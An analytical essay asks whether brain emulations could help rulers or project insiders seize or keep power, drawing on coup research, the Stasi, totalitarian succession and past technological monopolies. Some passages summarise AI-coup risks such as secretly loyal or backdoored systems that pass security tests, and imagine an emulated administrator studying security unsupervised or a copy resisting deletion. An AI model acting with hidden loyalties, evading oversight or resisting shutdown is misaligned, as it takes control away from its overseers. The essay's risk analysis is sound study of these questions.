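In March 1920 rebel German troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, as chancellor. The army's leaders refused to fire on the rebels, and the elected government fled. But senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike cut off much of Berlin's water, gas and electricity. Kapp gave up after four days. Emulations might have replaced the civil servants and bankers, but he would still have needed workers to keep the utilities running.

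### How many people does a ruler need?

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the selectorate, everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be a million party members and the winning coalition 300 generals, ministers and police chiefs. In a democracy, the leader may need the support of about half the voters.

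Even harsh dictators usually have to please a coalition. Caplan writes in his lecture notes that very few dictatorships have had only "one decisive voter", though Stalin's Soviet Union and the Kims' North Korea came close. Other dictators risk a coup if they ignore the people around them.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, model how a leader pays for support. The leader spends revenue on public goods, which benefit everyone, and on private rewards, which go only to the coalition:

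R + N·r·f(g) ≥ p·g + W·z

N residents pay tax at rate r on what they produce, f(g), which rises with the amount of public goods, g. The leader also receives R, income that needs little work from citizens, such as oil money or foreign aid. The leader buys public goods at price p and gives a private reward, z, to each of the W members of the coalition. The leader can spend the rest freely, and a smaller coalition leaves more of it.

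A rival can tempt coalition members with a better offer today but can't credibly promise to keep them. Once in power, the rival will pick favourites from the whole selectorate of S people, so each defector has only a W/S chance of being among them. The leader therefore survives if:

[v(g) + u(z)] − [v(ĝ) + u(ẑ)] + [δ/(1 − δ)]·(1 − W/S)·u(z) ≥ 0

Here v and u measure how much people value public goods and private rewards. The first bracket is what a member gets now, and the second is the rival's best opening offer. The rest is the future reward that a defector risks losing, where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight members give to the future. If the coalition is 300 people out of a million, a defector will almost certainly lose those rewards for good, so the leader can keep members loyal with small rewards. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that democratic leaders stay in office about half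 as long as autocrats on average.

If copies did the work of ministers and police chiefs, W would shrink. Profit from emulated labour would also count towards R, because the ruler could collect it without needing residents to work. Oil gives some idea of what might follow. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data on 134 countries between 1962 and 1999, extra oil exports worth 10% of GDP were associated with a small fall in coalition size, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the coalition was already small and the threat of revolution was growing. An economy run mostly on emulations might make R far larger than oil ever has, but at today's prices an emulated official would cost hundreds of dollars an hour, which would reduce R.

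Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the theory's founding book used a statistical technique that biased its results by leaving out relevant variables. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether the two groups mean much in autocracies that have no working rules for choosing a leader. Those are the countries where a copied staff would be most worrying, so the theory is better for identifying whom a ruler depends on than for predicting how long the ruler will last.

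It also suggests that a ruler could replace too many people. Suppose copies take over so much of the state that only 12 humans still have a say in who leads, and the ruler needs ten of them. A defector would then have a 10 in 12 chance of keeping a place under the rival. If δ is 0.5, the future reward a defector puts at risk falls from almost all of u(z) to a sixth of it. The ruler would have fewer supporters but would have to pay each one much more to stay loyal.

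### Coups and the appearance of winning

A plotter needs cooperation more urgently than an established ruler does, because other officers can still stop the plot. For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half of the attempts failed. According to Lawfare, Singh found at least one attempt in that period in half the countries of Asia and 80% of those in sub-Saharan Africa.

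Singh explains coup attempts as coordination games, in which each officer wants to end up on the winning side and the winner depends on what officers expect one another to do. He rejects older views that compare coups to battles or elections, according to a review in War on the Rocks. Plotters try to bluff senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already joined them. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook, and higher-ranking plotters succeed more often.

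In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh explains that plotters seize the main television and radio stations and shut down the others because a coup has to look inevitable. The Turkish plotters of 2016 failed to do this, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appealed to the public on live television by video call.

If Singh is right, a plotter would have to replace only part of an army with copies. Suppose a country has 100 garrison commanders, and each will join a coup only if at least 40 garrisons have already joined. Nobody will join unless the plotter can bluff them into believing that 40 already have. But if copies loyal to the plotter command 40 garrisons, the other 60 commanders have reason to follow without being deceived. A few more copies in army communications and at the main broadcasters could make sure those commanders hear that the 40 have joined.

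Loyalty may matter more than Singh allows. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that one of his example coups collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. An operator that had filled those posts with its own copies would not face such officers.

But copying one commander many times would be risky for the ruler. Dictators often keep several rival forces so that no single general can overthrow them. If copies of one general led all those forces and one copy turned against the ruler, the others might do the same for the same reasons. They would have much less trouble coordinating a coup than ordinary generals do.

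### Does the argument about AI workforces carry over?

Shulman takes the replacement argument to its extreme by imagining a state in which tested copies staff the army, bureaucracy and police, and perhaps one copy watches each of the other residents. Its ruler would no longer need the consent of the people who carry out orders, because they would be copies chosen for their willingness. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a parallel argument about artificial intelligence and identifies three risk factors.

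Military and government leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. They could also use emulations, but the operator would have to secure loyalty in a different way. An AI company trains a system to follow a particular person's orders, while an emulated colonel would still have the original's oath, family ties and opinions. The operator would have to find someone already loyal to the ruler, or learn to edit emulations of people who weren't.

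The second is that an AI project's leaders could secretly build systems that pass security tests and later act for those leaders. The human equivalent is a mole, such as Günter Guillaume, an East German spy who became a personal aide to the West German chancellor Willy Brandt before being arrested in 1974. If West Germany had scanned Guillaume and copied him for his efficiency, it would have put an East German agent in every office that used a copy. Copying would make a mole more dangerous, though catching one copy would expose all the others.

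Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's third factor is exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack. A sole emulation project would also have exclusive access to its emulations, but they would be faster and more numerous than the people it scanned, not cleverer. At the lower estimate of computing needs, the largest current data centre could run 95 weapons designers at ten times human speed, doing 950 designer-years of work each year. That would be extremely valuable to a small group, but large states already employ thousands of weapons designers.

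All three factors would also matter only if the operator still needed copied people by then, and advanced AI might be able to do the same jobs sooner.

### Staffing a secret police

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of about 16 million, or one for every 175 people. An operator who started a fresh copy every hour would get about 22 hours of good work a day, every day of the year, whereas a human officer might manage seven good hours on 220 days. About 17,500 copies running at once could therefore put in as many good hours as the whole ministry.

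One watcher for every two residents would require 8 million copies, and Shulman's limit of one watcher per resident would require 16 million. The last column below shows how little computing each emulation could use if one site the size of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre now operating, ran them all.

| Staff to replace | Emulations | Power at 1 megawatt each | Operations per second available to each |
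|---|---|---|---|
| Stasi, one copy per officer | 91,000 | 91 gigawatts | about 10^16 |
| Stasi, same hours of good work | 17,500 | 17.5 gigawatts | about 5 × 10^16 |
| One watcher per two residents | 8 million | 8,000 gigawatts | about 10^14 |

An emulation that needs 10^18 operations per second would use one megawatt. At that level, replacing the Stasi would take about 18 sites like Colossus 2 and about $525 billion of chips. A very rich government could pay for that, though human officers would be far cheaper. One emulated watcher for every two residents would need more electricity than the world generates, and the chips would cost about twice what the world economy produces in a year.

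The 8 million watchers would fit into one data centre only if emulating each brain took less than 10^15 operations per second, the lowest estimate in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. At 10^15, they would need eight or nine such data centres.

An operator might need far fewer watchers. Most people do nothing of interest to a secret police force on most days, and ordinary software could pick out messages and camera footage for a copy to review. But the copies would still miss much of what the Stasi learned from its 170,000 or more informers, who were often colleagues, neighbours and friends of the people they reported on. A copy in a data centre could read people's emails, but they would not complain to it about the government as they might to a friend over dinner. The operator would still have to recruit informers, who could lie or refuse.

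East Germany also shows that a government can fall even when it has plenty of watchers, since the Stasi was near its largest when the state collapsed. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces there did not attack them. The Soviet Union had also stopped offering troops to save the government. A few thousand copied officers willing to fire on the crowd might have helped the government, though millions more watchers probably would not have.

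### What ended the totalitarian states?

Caplan examined how totalitarian regimes end in his 2008 chapter *The totalitarian threat*. In extracts he published on Econlib (2005) while writing the chapter, he notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's was destroyed in a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao died. Caplan's two causes are therefore foreign defeat and failed succession, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises them the same way.

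Succession is difficult because the next leaders must be as committed as the founder. Caplan argues that a totalitarian state with freer rivals must let possible successors see the outside world to avoid falling behind, but what they see may demoralise them. According to a reader's summary of his later argument, in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, communism collapsed because its rulers lost their nerve after Stalin, ending with Gorbachev. Caplan concludes that the most dangerous technology would be one that solved succession, and that the most dangerous political change would be a move towards world government, presumably because it would remove the freer rivals.

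A regime could solve the problem of succession by scanning its founder and making the emulation his heir. One reader of Caplan's extracts suggested that cloning might help dynasties whose heirs are less formidable than their founders. An emulation would be a much better heir than a clone, because it would also have the founder's memories and opinions. It could run indefinitely, or the regime could restart it from a saved state if it began to soften. But present methods would require the founder to die for the scan, and the generals would have to obey a program when one of them could take power himself.

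Obedient copies of the staff wouldn't stop a successor from opening the prisons, because they would carry out the order. They would be more useful to officials trying to reverse such a decision. The Soviet plotters of 1991, for example, could not find a unit willing to attack the parliament. Copied staff also wouldn't prevent foreign defeat, and a government that kept replacing its officials with old copies might learn so slowly that it became easier to beat.

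Caplan also argues that totalitarian governments needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power. They killed more than 100 million civilians, mainly in trying to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants. An operator could find one willing servant and copy her. The resulting regime might kill far fewer people than Stalin's did and still be harder to remove.

After reading the whole volume on global catastrophes that included his chapter, Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that only nuclear war gave him pause.

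### What good are 15,000 copies of one accountant?

Robert Bradbury raised this question with Hanson on a futurist mailing list in July 2000. Hanson had argued that companies would make most of the first uploads, and that these uploads would fill many jobs before most individuals could afford to upload themselves. Bradbury thought that employers in a changing economy would want workers who learned new skills faster than humans. He imagined companies trying to swap 4,000 physicians and 3,000 scriptwriters for 400 nanoengineers. Hanson (2000) replied in *Re* that copies only have to be as good as well-paid humans to earn as much, and that learning faster might be better but wasn't necessary.

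Hanson's answer works for an employer who needs accountants, but a ruler also needs judges, doctors and air traffic controllers. An extra thousand accountants won't help much if the controllers walk out. A copy of the accountant could retrain as a controller, and at ten times human speed she could finish three years of reading in under four months. But she would still have to practice with real aircraft at human speed, and she might be bad at the job.

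Identical staff would have the advantage of being fairly predictable. Hanson suggested in 1994 that standardised workers might do well in fields such as contract law, because clients would know what they were getting. A minister who had worked with one copy of a tax inspector would know roughly how the others would behave.

The drawback is that copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a ruler asks n advisers to estimate how many soldiers would obey an order, and averages their answers. If the advisers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ, the number of fully independent advisers who would give an equally reliable average is:

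n_effective = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

A ruler with 1,000 advisers gets the equivalent of about ten independent opinions if the correlation between advisers is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5. Nobody has an emulation to measure, but the correlation between copies of one person reading the same reports would probably be closer to 1 than to 0.1, so asking a thousand of them might be little better than asking one.

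The ruler's opponents could also exploit this. A smuggler who found a way to fool one copied customs officer could use it at every port. Human officers follow the same rulebook, but one who had worked in a warehouse might notice that the boxes are too heavy.

An operator could reduce these shared errors by scanning people with different backgrounds, but that would cost more. Each new template might also object to different orders, so improving the workforce's judgement in this way would make it harder to control.

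### Soldiers, electricity and chips

In 1994 Hanson saw no clear military implications in emulation, apart from the risks of a sudden transition and of change in general. An emulated soldier with a recent saved state need not fear death. If she is hit, her skills survive and her commander loses only a body and a computer. Hanson treated this as another case of labour getting cheaper. He argued that we can infer little from this about whether attack is cheaper than defence, or how quickly a country can build up its forces.

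Shulman thinks a willingness to accept deletion could matter in war. He imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. For ordinary people, attacking would mean a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could treat the same losses as routine deletion and replace its members once it had built new hardware with what it captured. This would work only if the saved states survived and the attacker could still make computers after the retaliation, which seems doubtful if its chip factories were hit.

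Hanson's argument works better for a war between two countries that both have emulations, since both would get cheaper soldiers, than for one country where only the ruler has them. Kapp had enough soldiers to take Berlin but not enough officials to govern it. He lacked the cheap, willing labour that emulations could provide.

Copies would still need machines to use force. An emulated pilot could fly an armed drone over a crowd, but arresting the crowd's leaders requires climbing stairs, opening doors and holding people who struggle. Until robots can do that reliably, the ruler will need human police, who may refuse to act against a crowd that includes their relatives.

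The ruler would also depend on outsiders for supplies, and some could exert pressure much sooner than others. Grid workers could cut a data centre's power in minutes, but its backup generators might run for a day or two without more fuel. If farmers stopped delivering food, the copies could keep working, but the ruler's human police would go hungry within weeks. A boycott by foreign chipmakers might take years to hurt a ruler whose machines were new, so it would do little to stop a coup in progress. Technicians inside the data centre could act fastest, by switching off the machines.

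## Could insiders take control by uploading themselves first?

Insiders could gain a lot of influence by becoming the first emulations, but they probably couldn't take control this way unless they or their allies also ran the computers. Insiders in an emulation project include its founders and funders, the staff who scan brains and label the results, the system administrators who can start and stop the computers, and the volunteers who sign up early.

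### Why insiders might go first

Because scanning destroys the brain, an early project would have few candidates, and many of them would be people who already believed in it. Fortune (2018) described one such group, the customers of a startup called Nectome, which planned to embalm the brains of terminally ill people while the patients were still alive. Its founders called the procedure "100% fatal". One customer was Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Nectome. Signing up was a limited commitment, since the 25 people on the waiting list had each paid a refundable $10,000 deposit for a service that was not yet on sale, according to MIT Technology Review.

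People who expect to live on as the copy have less reason to fear the scan. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Hanson suggested in 1994 that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, if permission to experiment on their brains was easier to get.

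A technician could hardly scan himself in secret, because one human brain would occupy thousands of microscopes for a year or more. But scanning staff and administrators would have influence in other ways, such as by deciding how the software interpreted a scan or which copies ran.

### Would companies choose the first templates?

Hanson (2000) argued in *Corporate Uploads Take Over* that companies would make most of the first uploads. His claim is about employers rather than people plotting to take control. He assumed that uploads would become cheap enough to work for less than people earn while human labour is still valuable (so before strong AI), and well before most individuals can afford a scan that leaves them alive. Under those conditions, he argued, the corporate uploads would also have a first-mover advantage in filling jobs.

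Robert Bradbury doubted that the hardware would be cheap enough in time. He thought the first upload's computer would fill a room, and that it might take another 10 to 15 years before running an upload cost less than feeding a person. By then, uploads would have to compete with people whose brains were linked to computers. Hanson answered that wages had risen for centuries while computing got cheaper, and that most technology that improved people would improve uploads too. He thought that if an employer could choose between a person at $50,000 a year and an upload at $500, no campaign for "real" workers would hold uploads back for long.

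Bradbury also told Hanson that a billion-dollar project would be hard to keep secret. The board would have to tell investors, who would like the idea until they realised that it could make their own education and experience worthless. He later argued that most people would prefer to upload gradually, by connecting their living brains to machines, and that investment might go to that instead. Hanson replied that gradual uploading would come too late unless its price fell very suddenly. If costs fell slowly, scanning one person and making billions of copies would become profitable before scanning millions of people did. He conceded that AI might have filled the jobs before the first upload arrived.

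Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list, expected voters to restrict uploads rather than lose their jobs. Hanson thought this would depend on how many voters owned investments that gained from uploads, and on how hard other countries would try to stop a country that allowed uploads and got rich.

Bradbury's objection about cost looks strongest today. If an emulation needs 10^18 operations per second, running one all year would cost about $6.6 million, or 130 times the $50,000 salary in Hanson's example. A company could still profit from copying somebody whose work was worth that much, and an emulation project might find such people among its own staff. Its most urgent work would be improving the emulation software, and few outsiders would know how. Bradbury himself said that any company president would want copies of his best engineers. The company would therefore have a commercial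 reason to copy some of the same insiders whom a cautious project would want to exclude. Investors who feared for their careers might also change their minds if the company offered them a place among the first templates.

### Who should go first?

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose a three-stage selection process. The project would advertise as widely as possible, collecting basic information and a short essay from each applicant. Those who passed would take personality tests, made long and tedious to put off anyone who wasn't serious. A small group would then live with one another and the research team for as long as the project could afford, learning useful skills and having time to withdraw.

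Feygin and colleagues say the chosen person should be an informed volunteer aged 21 to 65, with no serious brain injury, no violent convictions and none of a list of psychiatric diagnoses. They want someone compassionate, contented and good with people, who cares about justice and is not much motivated by power or tradition. They would bar everyone on the research team, along with their close relatives, because staff might feel pressure to volunteer and researchers couldn't stay objective about a colleague. The rule would also make it harder for insiders to use the project for themselves.

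Feygin and colleagues' conclusion weakens the ban on insiders. It calls for a first upload who is experienced in AI research, and preferably for a whole team of AI safety researchers uploaded together. A project that hired such people as advisers would have to either pass over its best candidates or break its ban. The criteria also fit badly with destructive scanning, because present methods would require a healthy 30-year-old to die, while much of the proposed aftercare is for a living donor. The recommended mild person who avoids conflict may also be especially unlikely to refuse an illegitimate order.

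The ban on staff comes from the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read human DNA, which stopped its laboratories' staff from donating. The case of Celera Genomics, a private competitor, shows how a founder can get round such arrangements. Celera had said that its DNA came from anonymous donors. *Venter Reveals Sequels to Sequencing* (Steinberg) reports that Craig Venter, while still the company's president, declined to comment on a rumour that he was one of the five donors. According to the Progress Educational Trust, he later announced that the data came largely from his own DNA, and some Celera scientists complained that he had subverted their agreements on anonymity. In 2007 his own institute published a fuller genome of a single individual, whom it named as Venter (J. Craig Venter Institute, 2007).

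Venter said he was curious about his genes, and being the donor gave him no power over anyone. But his case shows that the head of a project can become its main template without most people knowing. A founder would find this harder to hide in an emulation project, because the emulation would remember his name and could tell anyone allowed to talk to it.

### What the first emulation would gain

The project would probably debug its software by testing it on the first brain that worked. Later customers might then prefer copies of that person, because the project would know how the copies behaved and what they could do. Hanson called early uploads a "proven commodity" for this reason, and it was part of why he thought a few dozen templates might fill most jobs.

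An early emulation would also gain experience. If a project could scan one person a year and ran the first emulation at ten times human speed, it would have worked for ten subjective years before the second existed. By then it might be training newcomers, checking their scans or advising on whom to scan next. An insider's copy would keep any hidden loyalty he had, and it could reach such posts sooner than a stranger's because the staff would know him and the copy would already understand the project's systems.

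The time an emulation needs for a task is the task's subjective length divided by the emulation's speed. A year has about 8,766 hours, so an emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed experiences a year in about 8 hours and 46 minutes. The table compares three speeds. The weekend is the 63 hours from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, and the power figures are based on 10^18 operations per second at normal speed.

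| Speed | One subjective year takes | Subjective time in a weekend | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 37 days | 26 days | 10 megawatts |
| 100 times | 3.7 days | 8.6 months | 100 megawatts |
| 1,000 times | 8.8 hours | 7.2 years | 1 gigawatt |

An administrator's copy that ran unsupervised at the highest speed could spend seven years over a weekend studying the project's security. But this would take slightly more power than the largest AI data centre draws, and somebody would notice that one copy was using every machine. The chips would also have to pass signals between neighbouring neurons in roughly a microsecond, instead of the millisecond a brain takes, and light in a glass fibre travels only about 200 metres in that time. If emulation needed only 10^15 operations per second, one megawatt would be enough, and the copy would be much easier to overlook.

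Speed helps most with work the emulation can do alone. If a human colleague took ten minutes to answer a question, an emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed would experience the wait as about a week. Hanson also suggested that uploads might go mad or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred subjective years. At that speed, 300 subjective years would pass in about 110 days.

### Why the first emulation might still be powerless

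Suppose Martin, head of operations at an uploading project owned by a rich investor, arranges to be the first person it uploads, hoping to run the project once he is software. The scan kills him, and the investor cancels his passwords the same day. His copy remembers everything Martin knew but has no job, no body and probably no legal claim to Martin's shares. It can't choose how fast it runs, and the investor can use it as an ordinary worker or leave it in storage.

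The copy may not work properly either. Hanson expected most brain models that were not quite good enough to go crazy or attempt suicide, perhaps because they got something like the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong. An insider who let others go first would be more likely to survive as a sane emulation, but one of those others might then become the default template. Engineers would also study the first emulation most closely, which would make it the easiest to predict and control.

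Martin's other problem is that his copy might not share his plans for long. Because it starts with his memories and ambitions, it will want power for itself rather than for him. If a future scanning method left Martin alive, he and his copy would know the same secrets, both would want to be in charge, and either could expose the other. An insider who cared more about a cause than about his own position would have a more reliable ally in his copy.

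The owner wants a useful worker that can be copied and reverted, Martin wants to escape death or gain control, and the copy wants at least not to be deleted. If the scan is destructive, Martin dies before the copy wakes, so the three are never all active at once. He can affect what happens after the scan only through arrangements he made in advance.

| Conditions | Who probably prevails |
|---|---|
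| People loyal to the owner run the machines, and the project has other templates | The owner |
| Martin survives the scan, runs the machines, and nobody checks what he does | Martin |
| The copy runs the machines, and nobody else can replace it or switch it off | The copy |
| The project needs the copy's work, but the owner can still switch it off | Usually the owner |

In the last case, the copy could go on strike. The owner could respond by reverting it to an earlier state, so the strike would be more likely to work if the copy's recent knowledge was hard to replace or a deadline was close. If starting, reverting or deleting an emulation took more than one person, neither Martin nor the owner could easily win in secret.

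An ambitious administrator would therefore usually do better to stay alive, keep his access and have someone loyal to him scanned instead. Uploading himself makes more sense if he is dying or would accept death to leave copies serving his cause. A founder who owns the project doesn't have to worry about a hostile owner while he is alive, but when the scan kills him, his shares and passwords go to other people, and his copy depends on them to keep their promises.

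### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco by treaty to enrich uranium. Its centrifuges could make fuel for power stations or material for nuclear weapons. The three governments were responsible for protecting the designs, but Urenco lost some of its most sensitive technology through a contractor's employee. Agents of Pakistan and Iraq stole centrifuge technology in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

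Laufer (2005), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, describes the best-known case. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor in May 1972. Within a week he visited the enrichment plant with his employer's consent but without official clearance. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. Later that year Urenco's Dutch partner gave him German centrifuge designs to translate, with 16 days of unsupervised access. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years later.

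Khan's employers made it easier for him to steal the designs. According to *The Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of a British government file, a misunderstanding over his clearance gave him access to secret papers he should not have seen. His employers also let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. The file contains no sign that he planned to steal anything when he started in 1972, so better vetting at hiring might have found nothing. His loyalties may have become dangerous only after India's nuclear test.

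There were warning signs later. Khan asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings, and someone offered staff trips to Pakistan. The sources disagree about when officials became suspicious. Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he was hired, while the British file dates the first concerns to 1975. His employer didn't move him off enrichment work until October 1975, and he could still travel to the Netherlands after he had left. An emulation project could watch for similar behaviour, such as an administrator asking about scans outside his job or a founder wanting an exception to the ban on staff templates. It would have to keep checking people it had trusted for years.

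Khan did gain power, but Pakistan's government gave it to him. The prime minister put him in charge of his own enrichment laboratory in 1976, and the government forced him to retire in 2001. In 2004 he confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad and spent the next five years under house arrest, although most Pakistanis regard him as a national hero, according to the Nuclear Museum.

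The comparison with Khan fits an insider who steals someone else's scan better than one who uploads himself. Khan lived to use what he took, and he left Urenco to work for a government that wanted him, whereas a self-uploader would die and wake up on the project's own machines. Khan also needed a laboratory, suppliers and years of engineering to turn drawings into enriched uranium. A thief with a finished emulation and its software would need only enough suitable computers, but the emulation, unlike Khan's drawings, could refuse to work or try to warn someone.

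## How does a sole emulation project compare with past technological monopolies?

Modern monopolies on strategic technology have mostly lasted months or years, and nobody has used one to rule the world. A sole emulation project would probably face the same limits, unless emulation made its economy grow far faster than any economy ever has, in which case even a one-year lead might be overwhelming.

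### What would total dominance mean?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls a lead in technology and other resources a "decisive strategic advantage" if it would let its holder take over the world. The holder might then create a singleton, which Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, able to defeat any threat to its supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. His examples include a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and an uploaded person who becomes superintelligent and takes over.

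Bostrom thinks a singleton could end arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. The main danger is that a bad singleton would have no rivals. Today, people can emigrate from a badly governed country, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, and its citizens can see people elsewhere living better. Caplan thought pressures like these helped bring down totalitarian states. Bostrom suggests that a singleton with good enough surveillance might never fall.

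A group with a decisive advantage might not use it, partly because conspirators have to fear one another. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, sixty of whom could seize power and shut out the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the other twenty-five, and so on, which gives all hundred a reason to leave the existing rules alone. Copies of one person might trust one another more, though each copy of an ambitious person could also want to be the one in charge.

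### How long do leads last?

Bostrom compared when the Cold War superpowers acquired six technologies that both considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
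| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The 36-month fusion lag doesn't match the dates given for it. The lag probably runs to November 1955, when the Soviets tested their first two-stage hydrogen bomb. Their 1953 device got most of its energy from fission.

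The median lag is 20 months, but all six cases were races between two rich states that spied on each other and badly wanted to catch up. A monopoly can last much longer if others aren't trying to copy the technology or don't know where to start. China kept silk-making secret for over two thousand years, with death as the penalty for revealing it, and Europeans took roughly a thousand years to copy Chinese porcelain. Bostrom thinks such gaps have narrowed because knowledge now spreads faster.

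He also gives a case that involved no factories. British intelligence had the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, by the early 1970s, and academics independently rediscovered them in 1976 and 1978. The rules for turning a brain scan into a working mind might also be rediscovered independently, since they too would be small enough to write down.

Emulation also needs a lot of equipment and many kinds of expertise, so Bostrom expects it to take a large, well-funded project. Governments could monitor such a project fairly easily, and he thinks steady advances would probably come before the breakthrough. Rivals would therefore have some warning, and a few months to a few years seems a reasonable guess for the first project's lead.

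### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with one until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Spying helped the Soviet Union get the bomb sooner. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, an American officer inspecting cargo bound for the Soviet Union found papers about uranium and heavy water, and a map marked with the Manhattan Project's name.

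Bostrom notes that Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both favoured threatening or launching a nuclear attack while the United States had a nuclear monopoly. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), members of an online reading group on Bostrom's book disagreed about whether this would have worked. Joshua Fox suggested that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and made more bombs before the Soviets recovered. Another reader replied that the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and still won, and that losing a few more cities might only have prompted it to occupy the rest of Europe.

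The second argument is stronger for the early years, when the United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later. It had many more by 1949, but by then its monopoly was nearly over. The government never attempted conquest, and in 1946 it offered to give up the monopoly under international control, but Stalin refused.

Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside it would have struggled to. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The scientists answered to the army, the army to the government and the government to voters. An atomic bomb is also a poor tool for ruling at home, because it can destroy a city but is no use for collecting taxes or arresting people.

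### The East India Company

The East India Company is a looser comparison, because its monopoly was legal rather than technological. In 1600 Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants the exclusive right to English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. For a century and a half the company mostly traded from fortified posts.

In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company, with about 3,000 soldiers, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. The ruler had roughly 50,000 men, but one of his commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to hold his troops back, and the company put him on the throne as a reward. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to tax Bengal and neighbouring provinces, home to some 20 million people. The company used the taxes to pay for an army, which conquered more territory to tax. By the early 1800s it had around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

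Better weapons and drill helped the company at first, but Indian states soon hired European officers and caught up. Mysore destroyed a company force at Pollilur in 1780. The company kept expanding anyway, largely because it could borrow heavily and pay its troops on time, and because it kept finding local allies, as the Spanish had in Mexico and Peru. Fox cited the Spanish conquests as cases in which a few hundred men had a decisive advantage, but others in the reading group pointed out that the conquests also depended heavily on local rebels and European diseases.

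Parliament slowly took over the East India Company. In 1773, when the company was close to bankruptcy, Parliament lent it money and began regulating it in return. A government board took control of the company's political decisions in 1784, and by 1833 Parliament had ended its trading monopolies.

In 1857, the East India Company put 85 of its soldiers at Meerut in irons for refusing cartridges that they believed were greased with cow and pig fat. The regiments there rebelled the next day, and most of the Bengal army followed. The company's forces and British troops eventually defeated the rebels, but in 1858 the British government took over the company's territory, ending about a century of company rule over a large part of India.

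In England, the East India Company relied on money for influence. When Parliament investigated its bribes to politicians in 1695, the company's former governor, Sir Thomas Cooke, refused to say who had received them and was locked in the Tower of London. The company's army could not have helped him, because it was months away by sea and the Royal Navy controlled the route.

### The Bell telephone system

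Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and his backers' company had the American market almost to itself until the main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of rivals then appeared, and by 1907 they operated about half of the country's telephones.

Bell regained its dominance by buying many competing telephone companies and refusing to connect others to its long-distance lines. In 1913, facing an antitrust case, it agreed to connect independent companies and to stop buying competitors without approval. The agreement left it dominant under government supervision for another 70 years. A 1956 settlement made it license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, and largely kept it out of other businesses. Another antitrust case broke it up in 1984, when it had about a million employees.

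Telephone companies tend towards monopoly because people want to join the network that everyone else has joined. An emulation project would have less of this advantage. An employer might prefer a familiar template, but an emulated accountant from one supplier could send spreadsheets to an emulated lawyer from another.

Bell could do its customers some harm. Between 1964 and 1970 it secretly monitored about 33 million long-distance calls to catch people using devices to avoid paying. It could also have cut off a politician's telephone. But it had no police, and its staff could resist, as about 350,000 telephone workers did by striking in 1947.

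### ASML and the machines that print chips

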